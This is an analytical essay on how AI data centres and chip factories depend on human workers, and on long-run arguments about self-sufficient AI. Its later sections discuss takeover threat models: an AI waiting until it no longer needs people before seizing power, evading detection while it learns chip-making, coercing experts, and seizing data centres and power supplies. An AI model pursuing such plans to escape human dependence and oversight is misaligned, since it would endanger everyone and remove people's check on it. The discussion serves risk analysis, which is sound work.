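The certificates that prove a website's identity to browsers expire on a fixed date, and those issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days. Software usually renews them, but if that software broke and nobody repaired it, users would lose access within seven months, even if the service itself still worked.

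### Construction jobs and operating jobs

JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, reports that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. About 1,500 people work on the site at the height of construction, but those jobs end when the building is finished, usually after 12 to 18 months.

The gap between construction and permanent jobs is smaller across a whole state than at a single site, because permanent jobs accumulate as more sites open. Georgia's state auditors counted 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 permanent jobs in 2025, according to Classet's *How many jobs does a data center create*.

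Estimates of data centre staff per megawatt differ by a factor of about two. VACo, an association of Virginia's counties, says the state has about 340 data centre buildings using 5,000 megawatts. At 50 workers per building, that is 3.4 workers per megawatt. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, estimates that as few as 23,000 people held permanent data centre jobs in the whole United States in 2024, or about 1.5 per megawatt.

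Large AI sites use more power in each building, so they may need fewer people per megawatt. Lightcast's *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 400 permanent staff per data centre. Oracle claims typically over a thousand per AI site (Pitcock, 2026, *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*). Oracle has an interest in promising jobs, but even a thousand people at a 1,000-megawatt site would be only one per megawatt.

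All these figures leave out the engineers who run the software from offices elsewhere, so they are a better guide to repair and maintenance than to incident response.

### A shortage of technicians and electricians

In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and a third had trouble keeping staff. Donnellan and colleagues found that the share reporting a lack of electrical skills rose from 25% in 2023 to 38%. In the United States, half of technician vacancies have been advertised for more than a month (Hale, 2026, *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*).

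Turnover is highest among junior and mid-level operations staff, who would be the next generation of experts. In Uptime Institute's *2025 Data Center Staffing and Recruitment Survey*, 57% of operators named this group as having especially high turnover. Meanwhile, almost a quarter of data centre staff could retire within ten years (Cawley, 2026, *Almost a quarter of data center staff could retire*).

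The recruitment firm Kelly Services suggests that data centres hire from telecommunications companies and electricity grid operators (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). This could shift the shortage of skilled workers to the grid that data centres depend on. Deloitte's *Data centers, power companies compete for workforce* reports that data centre job advertisements for electrical technicians have risen by more than 180%, and that power companies already see competition for skilled employees as a leading workforce problem.

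So far the shortage does not seem to have made ordinary data centres less reliable. In the same Uptime survey, the share of operators that had an outage in the previous three years fell from 50% to 47%. Vacancies partly reflect how fast the industry is growing, so a fall in investment would probably ease the shortage by freeing electricians from construction sites.

### The repair work at a site with 100,000 accelerators

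At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, about 9% a year, a site with 100,000 accelerators would need

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 0.09}{365} \approx 25 \text{ replacements a day}$$

If each chip replacement took three hours, including diagnosis and testing, the site would need about nine technicians on duty each day. Allowing for weekends and holidays, it would need to employ about 16. Chips and their memory caused only about half of the interruptions in Meta's run, so repairs to cables, power supplies, network equipment and cooling might double the number of technicians. With H100 chips the site would draw about 140 megawatts. At the staffing rates for Virginia and the United States, it would have between 210 and 480 staff, so replacing chips would occupy less than a tenth of them.

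The consequences of stopping this work depend on how much equipment each failure takes out of use. H100 servers usually hold eight chips. If operators withdrew a whole server whenever one of its chips failed, the share of servers still complete after a year without repairs would be

$$0.91^8 \approx 47\%$$

| Time without repairs | Chips broken | Servers with at least one broken chip |
|---|---|---|
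| 1 week | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 1 month | 0.8% | 6% |
| 3 months | 2.3% | 17% |
| 1 year | 9% | 53% |

A data centre that received no new chips for a year could keep about 91% of its capacity if technicians moved working chips from broken servers into others. Without technicians, it might lose more than half. The latter estimate is pessimistic, since some failed chips work again after a reset, and engineers can often adapt software to use the other seven chips in a server when one fails. The loss would also be gradual, so a site with 5% of its servers in reserve could go more than three weeks without repairs before it had to reduce service.

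### Staff cuts at Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, when it had about 7,500 employees. He told the BBC the following April that about 1,500 were left. Many former employees had predicted that the site would collapse within days or weeks, but it kept running.

Twitter failed more often for a time. The New York Times, citing the monitoring group NetBlocks, reported at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. In one, Twitter told users they had reached their daily limit for posts. According to the newsletter Platformer, an employee had accidentally deleted data from the service that set the limits, and the team responsible for that service had left in November. In March, an engineer's change stopped links and images from working.

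The outages had causes besides missing staff. Musk was changing the system quickly, and at the end of 2022 he closed a data centre in Sacramento. He later told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that he had not known Twitter's software contained 70,000 references to that site. A smaller staff that changed nothing might have had fewer outages, at least until something important expired or broke.

Twitter's experience is evidence that a software company won't suddenly collapse if most of its staff leave. The damage consisted of occasional mistakes that someone familiar with the system might have prevented or fixed sooner. An AI company would probably cope less well with such cuts, because it installs new kinds of chip and releases new models every few months.

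### Strikes at Samsung

Samsung makes memory for AI data centres and runs a foundry business that manufactures chips other companies design. Its workers went on strike for the first time in 2024, walking out for one day in June and then indefinitely from July. About 6,500 people took part, a small fraction of the workforce, and most were back by 5 August without winning any concessions, according to The Star's *Samsung employees return to work after strike fails to win concessions* (2024). Samsung said throughout that the strike would not disrupt its operations. The strike shows that Samsung could do without a few thousand employees for several weeks, but not how it would cope without most of its workforce.

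A larger protest followed on 23 April 2026, when many workers attended a rally at the Pyeongtaek factory complex and then skipped the night shift. The Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* reports that output that night fell by 18.4% on the memory lines and by 58.1% in the foundry business. The worst-affected foundry line lost 74.3% of its output, and the least affected memory line lost 3.2%.

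The newspaper attributes the difference to automation. A memory line makes huge numbers of a few standard products and needs little attention once it is stable. A foundry makes dozens or hundreds of designs at once and needs skilled staff to step in at various stages. This explanation is plausible, but the foundry lines may also have lost more of their staff to the rally. The figures came from the union, and Samsung declined to comment on them (Jin, 2026, *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*). They also count wafers moved between steps during one shift, so some of the work may have been delayed rather than lost.

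The unions then planned an 18-day strike from 21 May. Wafers can be ruined if they wait too long between certain steps, so Samsung began a "warm-down" a week ahead, moving unfinished wafers to a stage where they could wait safely and starting fewer new ones. The Financial News (2026) reported that some lines cut new wafers by about 30%. At Pyeongtaek, staff took about 15,000 containers holding 360,000 wafers off a memory line, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Can't Just Let Them Be Damaged Inside*. Samsung also shifted production towards the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators use (TrendForce, 2026, *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14*), so AI customers would probably have been among the last to run short.

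On 18 May a court ordered the unions to keep safety systems and wafer protection staffed at the usual level during a strike, with a penalty of 100 million won a day for each union that disobeyed (The Asia Business Daily, *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action*). Samsung wanted at least 7,000 people at work to comply with the order, while the union argued that the smaller weekend staff would be enough (The Financial News, 2026).

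Nearly 48,000 Samsung workers were due to strike, but the union suspended the action the day before, after reaching a tentative pay deal (RTÉ, 2026, *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal*). The effect a strike would have had on the factories is therefore unknown. Analysts had expected it to disrupt up to 4% of the output of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, and thought the production lines could take another two to three weeks to restart and stabilise (TrendForce, 2026, *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output*).

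Labour relations at Samsung remain unsettled. The company signed the wage agreement on 27 May, and in June a court rejected a challenge to it from a union of staff outside the chip business (권, 2026, *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*). By November, workers were forming a sixth union after reported divisions within the existing ones, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026).

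In June 2026, a strike by drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete in South Korea disrupted construction at Samsung's and SK Hynix's new chip factories (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). The strike threatened future capacity, but existing factories could keep operating.

### Work under pandemic restrictions

COVID-19 restrictions were a milder test, because most governments counted data centre staff as essential workers and let them travel to work. Operators sent fewer people to each site and postponed non-urgent maintenance. Internet services carried record traffic without a general breakdown, but this shows only that a reduced staff was enough for a while.

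Chip factories also needed people on site. When the Chinese city of Xi'an locked down in December 2021, Samsung adjusted operations at its memory factory there, and the American company Micron said a smaller workforce was affecting output at its assembly and testing plant. During Shanghai's lockdown the following spring, the chipmaker SMIC kept its factories running by having workers live on the premises.

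ASML, the maker of EUV scanners, replaced some travel with remote help, using headsets with cameras to guide local engineers through work that its own specialists would normally have done in person. The work still required a skilled person beside the machine.

In 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed container of 864 servers into the sea off Scotland and left it there for two years. Six of the 855 servers it tracked failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar test on land. Microsoft thought the nitrogen inside the container and the absence of people bumping into equipment had both helped. Ordinary servers can therefore run for two years without anyone touching them, but engineers managed these remotely from shore, and AI accelerators run much hotter and seem to fail more often.

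### How much of the work is automated

Software already handles most routine faults in some AI clusters, including those that Meta and Reflection AI used for training. Technicians still had to repair the broken machines, but the software meant they didn't have to do it in the middle of the night.

AI agents are also taking over diagnosis, often the longest part of incident response. In 2024 Meta reported that a tool based on a small language model put the right cause among its top five suggestions in 42% of investigations. AWS announced in December 2025 that its agent had found the cause of more than 86% of the internal incidents it had handled. The figures come from different companies and kinds of incident, so comparing them does not measure progress. Both count correct diagnoses, and an agent may still need permission or working tools to carry out the repair.

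Most data centre operators are cautious about giving that permission. In the 2026 Uptime survey, 71% would trust a properly trained AI system to analyse sensor data or rank alarms, but only 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and 16% would let it change the configuration of power and cooling equipment. Donnellan and colleagues also found that the share who expected AI to reduce human error had fallen from 51% to 40%. The largest AI companies may be less cautious. In 2018, Google gave an AI system direct control of cooling at several of its data centres, with engineers able to take over at any time.

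Robots do less of the physical work in data centres than people do. Robotic arms have fetched tapes in storage libraries for decades, and Novva, an American data centre company, has used four-legged robots to patrol its campus in Utah. Both jobs are simpler than finding a loose cable or replacing a chip in a crowded, liquid-cooled rack. Competition for technicians suggests that operators still rely on people for most repairs.

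### Whether automation erodes the skill to recover by hand

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases. But people lose skills they don't practise. They also understand the state of a system less well if they have only been watching it, so they have to work out what is happening before they can act. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

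Engineers can quickly lose practice at handling failures as software resolves more of them. In one Reflection AI run of about four weeks, software resolved 89 of 99 failures and staff dealt with the other ten. If the software had resolved 98, staff would have dealt with one. At that rate, each engineer in a team of twelve would handle about one failure a year, and it would probably be an unusual one.

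Several studies have found this kind of loss in other fields:

- In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft reasonably well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments.
- A 2025 study of four Polish clinics, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the clinics had introduced AI for other patients.
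- In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors.

The clinic study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The programming experiment was randomised, but it measured learning over about an hour, not the loss of an established skill. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things also learned more than those who just let it write the code. The pilots' results suggest that the thinking part of a skill fades faster than the physical part. That would be a problem for data centres, because recovering from a large outage mostly means working out which systems depend on which.

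Automation may also help, because it gives staff more time for training and its records can preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when an engineer retires. In the Uptime survey, 55% of operators would let AI write operating procedures. Human skill was never fully reliable either, since 89% of operators who had suffered a significant outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

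Nobody seems to have measured whether data centre staff recover from outages more slowly after automation takes over routine work. In October 2025, AWS's engineers had to repair the database address by hand and had no established procedure for the harder recovery that followed, but AWS's report contains no sign that they had lost skills. A company could test this by having staff restore an isolated copy of a service each year with the automation switched off, and comparing their times.

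## Long-run arguments about self-maintenance and rebuilding

People still repair AI data centres and run the factories that supply them. If AI systems and robots took over all of this work, the infrastructure would no longer fail for lack of human workers, though it could still fail in other ways. No such system exists, so arguments about it rest on forecasts, thought experiments and history. There are no failure records to check these arguments against, but they can help identify the assumptions behind a prediction.

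### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasters. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

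To keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their power equipment, buildings and chips. They could add copies for a while by making their software more efficient. To add more after that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

The milestone depends on how widely people have deployed AI as well as on what it can do. If people died out while they were still maintaining the power stations, even a very capable AI might lose its electricity before it could build robots to take over the work. Cotra expects AI companies and chip factories to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay this by more than a couple of years.

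Dependence on people can also decline gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which is about machine industry in space, argues that this dependence falls as a system makes more of its own inputs, and that high-precision supply chains are among the hardest parts of doing so. For example, a robot colony might make all its own steel and glass but still import every chip.

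*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats automation as financially self-sustaining once each advance generates enough extra saving, from income other than wages, to cover the extra investment it requires. An industry could meet this condition without being self-sufficient, because it could still need human technicians every day.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, puts the chance within twenty years at under 10%, gives a median estimate of fifty years, and sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

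Lee and Cotra disagree partly about robot hands. Lee points out that a human hand has a great many touch sensors and very fine control, and that picking something up without crushing it is harder for robots than dancing. Cotra suspects that poor control limits robots more than poor bodies do, and that better AI would therefore make existing machines much more useful. Binder (2026) supports her view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, noting that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do a lot under skilled control, though replacing a part in a crowded server rack may need better ones. Lee accepts that engineers could redesign some equipment to suit clumsy robots.

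Lee also worries about hardware repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If each robot ran for a week between repairs, and each repair took another robot one day, about a seventh of the workforce would be repairing the others. If a repair took a week, the robots would have no time for anything else. Neither figure includes the work of making spare parts.

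Making enough robots is a further obstacle. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the necessary abilities to a fleet of 100 million to a billion affordable ones. His example is Starship, whose delivery robots seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier but are still not everywhere. Cotra believes that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled output annually, total production would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. If output tripled annually, it would do so in the tenth and twelfth years. Cotra's forecast therefore requires very fast growth, a smaller fleet or a different technology. She thinks superintelligent AI might invent tiny self-replicating machines, possibly based on biology, but this is much more speculative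 than robots.

Binder expects investors to pay for rapid growth because a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks. Using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. But he assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work, so his calculation does not predict when self-sufficiency will arrive. The tables also group many products into each industry, which could hide a single input that robots cannot make.

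Lee is less sure about the incentive to automate chip factories. He thinks machines already do most of the routine work there, and that people remain because equipment sometimes breaks in ways only an expert can fix. Cotra replies that TSMC is not expanding fast enough for the demand she expects, so automation would be valuable if it let companies open more factories. The incentive is weaker for the thousands of minor inputs further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work, but Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of most jobs and people to do the rest.

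The last few tasks to be automated matter much more for self-sufficiency than for growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. If there were no people, a single task that machines couldn't do could stop production. If there were 100 essential tasks, each with an independent 99% chance of having been automated, the chance that all of them had been would be 37%. General-purpose robots would improve those odds, because a robot that could learn one of the tasks could probably learn nearly all of them.

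### AI directing a small human workforce

An easier milestone than full self-sufficiency would be an AI population that needs only a few people, none with special skills. These people would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more earlier, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly suggests that AI could design robots and manage the human workers who build them. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines superintelligent AI coaching unskilled construction workers through their phones.

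Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take to maintain and rebuild AI infrastructure. Cotra asks whether a few thousand could be enough, working alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are scattered around the world and each needs someone nearby. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole production chain and track how that number changes.

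The number of people needed to keep an AI system running also depends on how long it has to last. A very large data centre has perhaps a thousand permanent staff, who could keep it running for a while if the grid stayed up. Keeping it running for ten years would also require the people who work in power stations, chip factories and mines, and those who grow their food.

### Textbooks without technicians

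Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not written down, and often could not. Lee illustrates it by imagining that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

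Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that AI may also become a good enough learner to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The reply about training holds only if companies record the knowledge while the workers are still there. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives some reason to expect this, since AI can already extract working methods from experts' transcripts and eye movements. But a rare fault that nobody recorded would be missing from the training data.

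The speed of the factory, as well as the speed of the AI, would limit learning by trial and error. A wafer takes months to go through all its production steps. If each full trial took three months and depended on the result of the last, twenty trials would take five years. Engineers can test many individual steps much faster, and several factories could run different trials at once, so Lee's estimate of decades may be too pessimistic for a very capable AI.

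AI would also have an advantage over Lee's surviving humans, who would have to train each new technician. Once one AI system had learned to run a machine, copies of it could run every similar machine the same day. This would remove the shortage of experts, but a person or an AI system would still have to learn the skill the first time. The copies would also share any mistakes in what they had learned.

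### Whether an AI that killed everyone would survive

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, responds that if this happened in anything like today's society, the AI would probably doom itself too. Power stations would have no staff, and there would be no replacements for chips, which the group says last five to seven years.

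An AI could wait until it no longer needed people before seizing power, but AI Impacts argues that it would then have to test its skills first or risk its future on untested ones, and that people would notice an AI practising chip-making more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI might instead persuade or coerce the experts it needed, but there are many of them across the world. An AI that did not care about its long-term survival would have less reason to seize power, though AI Impacts accepts that murder-suicide would still be possible.

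Commenters on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, were not convinced (TAI means transformative AI). One argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once would foresee the problem. Another suggested that it could keep some people alive, find a simpler way to make chips, or build enough automated industry to give itself years to learn how to make repairs.

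These objections narrow AI Impacts' argument to the claim that an AI with long-term goals has good reason not to kill everyone before it is self-sufficient. The reply about detection may also weaken over time. If companies openly automate chip factories and power stations for profit, as Cotra expects, an AI would not have to practise in secret.

The argument does not rule out harm from an AI that plans badly. One LessWrong commenter compared this case to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In this scenario, the AI seizes data centres, communications and power supplies, does enormous harm, and later finds that nobody is left to maintain these systems, so both the AI and the people who depended on them lose.

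### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), it could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They call such a development lock-in when it greatly narrows how the long-term future could turn out.

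The argument starts from the fact that digital information can be copied exactly. An institution could store its goals as AI minds that it could consult about new situations, and keep copies in many places. It could restart old copies to check whether newer ones had drifted from the original goals, and settle random disagreements by majority vote. If errors are independent and each copy has a 1% chance of error, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among eleven is wrong less than once in a billion times.

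Error correction preserves information, but the machines that hold it still wear out. If chips lasted five years, an institution would need 200,000 generations of them in a million years. The argument therefore works only if AI can run mines, factories and power stations without human help, so it assumes that Cotra's milestone has been reached. The institution would also need a power supply that works in all conditions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using nuclear power or several years of stored energy to survive an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption that blocked out the sun.

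Very long lifetimes require extremely low yearly risks. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently ending human civilisation this century, or roughly one in a million a year. At that rate, the chance of lasting a million years is 37%. To reach 90%, the yearly risk from all causes would have to be about one in ten million. Finnveden and colleagues have good reasons to think AI would survive natural disasters better than people do, since it needs neither crops nor breathable air. But confirming by observation that the total risk is that low would take about 30 million years without a failure.

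Faults that every copy shares are a bigger problem than natural disasters. In the voting example, a design flaw that made all the copies wrong together 0.1% of the time would act like the shared term in the beta-factor model, keeping the error rate at 0.1% or more however many copies voted and however far apart they were stored.

Finnveden and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Their main uncertainty about hostile actors is cybersecurity, because centralisation might let an attack cause worldwide damage that a decentralised world would avoid. They also acknowledge that a central authority could be a single point of failure, and suggest having several sources interpret the institution's goals. They would brief copies of the AI differently before a vote, which would help more with errors caused by the briefing than with errors caused by the AI's underlying design.

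An institution could use AI systems with several different designs, but it would then be harder to ensure that they all understood its goals in the same way. It could also ban new technology to avoid unfamiliar problems, though Finnveden and colleagues accept that this might leave it unable to survive some later danger. Their case for preserving information is therefore much stronger than their case for keeping one institution working, and they themselves are less certain about keeping AI systems loyal than about storing information.

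### The rising cost of complexity

History is another reason to doubt that institutions can last for very long periods. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (1996), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, specialists and rules. Each addition takes resources to maintain, and later ones tend to achieve less. Eventually the society either finds more energy to sustain its complexity or collapses. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Dr. Joseph A. Tainter on models of collapse resiliency and sustainability* (2003) adds a third outcome, in which a society survives by simplifying.

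Tainter (2014), in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience*, argues that a resilient society needs spare capacity to solve new problems, and that accumulated complexity uses it up. In his best-known case, the Roman Empire responded to repeated crises with a larger army and bureaucracy, which it paid for with higher taxes and debased coins. AI infrastructure may be growing more complex in a similar way, as engineers add monitoring tools and backup systems after outages.

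Copying skilled workers would make problem-solving cheaper, but it might only postpone the difficulty. If each new layer of administration cost 1 unit and successive layers brought benefits of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, only the first four would be worth adding. If AI cut the cost of a layer to a tenth, three more would be worthwhile, but the eighth would not. The real pattern of benefits is unknown, and AI might find simpler solutions that remove old layers. Tainter's cases are also few and varied, so they serve better as a warning about hidden maintenance costs than as a forecast.

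### Whether a central planner could know enough

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and temporary. For example, a technician may know that one pump sounds wrong today, a fact that no central database contains. Hayek wrote that such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics". In *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, a column reprinted in Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu infers from this that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with such knowledge.

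Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's argument, because it can turn local knowledge into data and process far more of it than a human manager could. In their model, headquarters and two local managers invest effort in a business. If local knowledge cannot be transferred, output is higher when the managers own the equipment. If it can, central ownership is certain to do better when

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

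Here λ is the factor by which central coordination raises the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the return, before that increase, that a manager could achieve without headquarters. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60%. The condition compares how much the two arrangements produce but leaves out the risk that one central mistake stops every site.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also transfer knowledge from headquarters to local managers. Headquarters have tacit knowledge too, for example about supply chains and marketing, and local managers who gained it might do without headquarters.

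Hayek's argument about local knowledge applies less well to AI that can be copied than to a human planning office. An operator could put a copy at every site, where it could detect a faulty pump and act without asking anyone. But this decentralises decisions, so it does little to defend a system that sends every decision to one control plane. The copies would also learn different things, and the operator would have to either let them diverge or regularly reset them, which could erase their local knowledge.

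### Rebuilding after a civilisation-wide loss

Nobody has ever rebuilt an industrial civilisation, so any account of how it might go is speculative. After a nuclear war or a very severe pandemic, some people and equipment would probably survive, but their suppliers might not. The lifetimes in the table are rough estimates.

| What might survive | How long it could stay useful | What using it requires |
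|---|---|---|
| Model weights | About 30 years on archival tape, much less on some drives | A working reader, software and chips |
| Paper documents | Centuries if kept dry | Readers with enough background |
| AI accelerators | Years in heavy use, perhaps decades in storage | Power, cooling and networking equipment |
| Solar panels | 25 years or more | Batteries and electronics |
| Skilled workers | The rest of their working lives | Food, safety and tools |

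Model weights could be valuable because they condense a great deal of written knowledge, but they are useless without hardware. A model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, would need about fifty H100 chips just to hold it in memory. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 70 kilowatts, which would take roughly 1,000 ordinary solar panels, plus batteries for the night. A model with 100 billion weights, at one byte each, would fit on two chips and need about 40 panels, so survivors would probably start with a small model.

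A plausible order of work is:

1. Secure food, water and safety.
2. Restore local electricity from surviving panels, dams and generators.
3. Run a few salvaged computers with technical documents and a small model.
4. Make metals from scrap, then basic chemicals, motors and machine tools.
5. Rebuild transport, transformers and a regional grid.
6. Make simple chips with old methods.
7. Make advanced chips.

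Each stage of rebuilding would be useful on its own, like the stable units in Herbert Simon's parable of the watchmakers, so a setback at one stage need not undo the others. If AI survived without humans, it would not need food, but it would need working robots from the start.

The last two stages involve a circular dependence, because the machines that make chips contain chips. Survivors could use salvaged chips for a time. If they had a million accelerators and lost 9% a year, about 390,000 would be left after ten years and 59,000 after thirty. Ageing would increase the losses in later years, but keeping most of the chips switched off should reduce them.

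Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, in 2022, had 80 billion. That progress took 51 years in a growing world economy. People rebuilding the chip industry could skip the dead ends and use methods too slow for today's market, such as drawing circuits with electron beams. But they would have far fewer people and suppliers. If the salvaged chips ran out before new ones could be made, large AI models would be among the last technologies to return.

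### Fragility as a danger and as a safeguard

AI's fragility endangers people who rely on it, especially once hospitals or water companies have lost the staff who could do the work by hand. But a system that needs human help is also harder to misuse. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some leverage over them. He fears that full automation would remove this leverage, much as oil income already lets some rulers ignore their people. Finnveden and colleagues note that some regimes have fallen because soldiers or officials turned against them or stood aside, and that loyal AI systems would prevent this.

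If a regime or a hostile AI needed the cooperation of ten million workers, many of them could refuse. Cotra warns that once it needed only hundreds or thousands, a small group of willing or coerced people might be enough.

AI infrastructure's dependence on workers is a much better check on political power than its tendency to break down. A blackout can stop a hospital as easily as a secret police force, and a regime that controlled the remaining chips would probably supply the police first, whereas workers can choose which work to refuse. Operators could therefore protect data centres against storms and bad updates without weakening the check that workers provide. Replacing technicians with robots would weaken it, even though the robots would keep services running through a pandemic.
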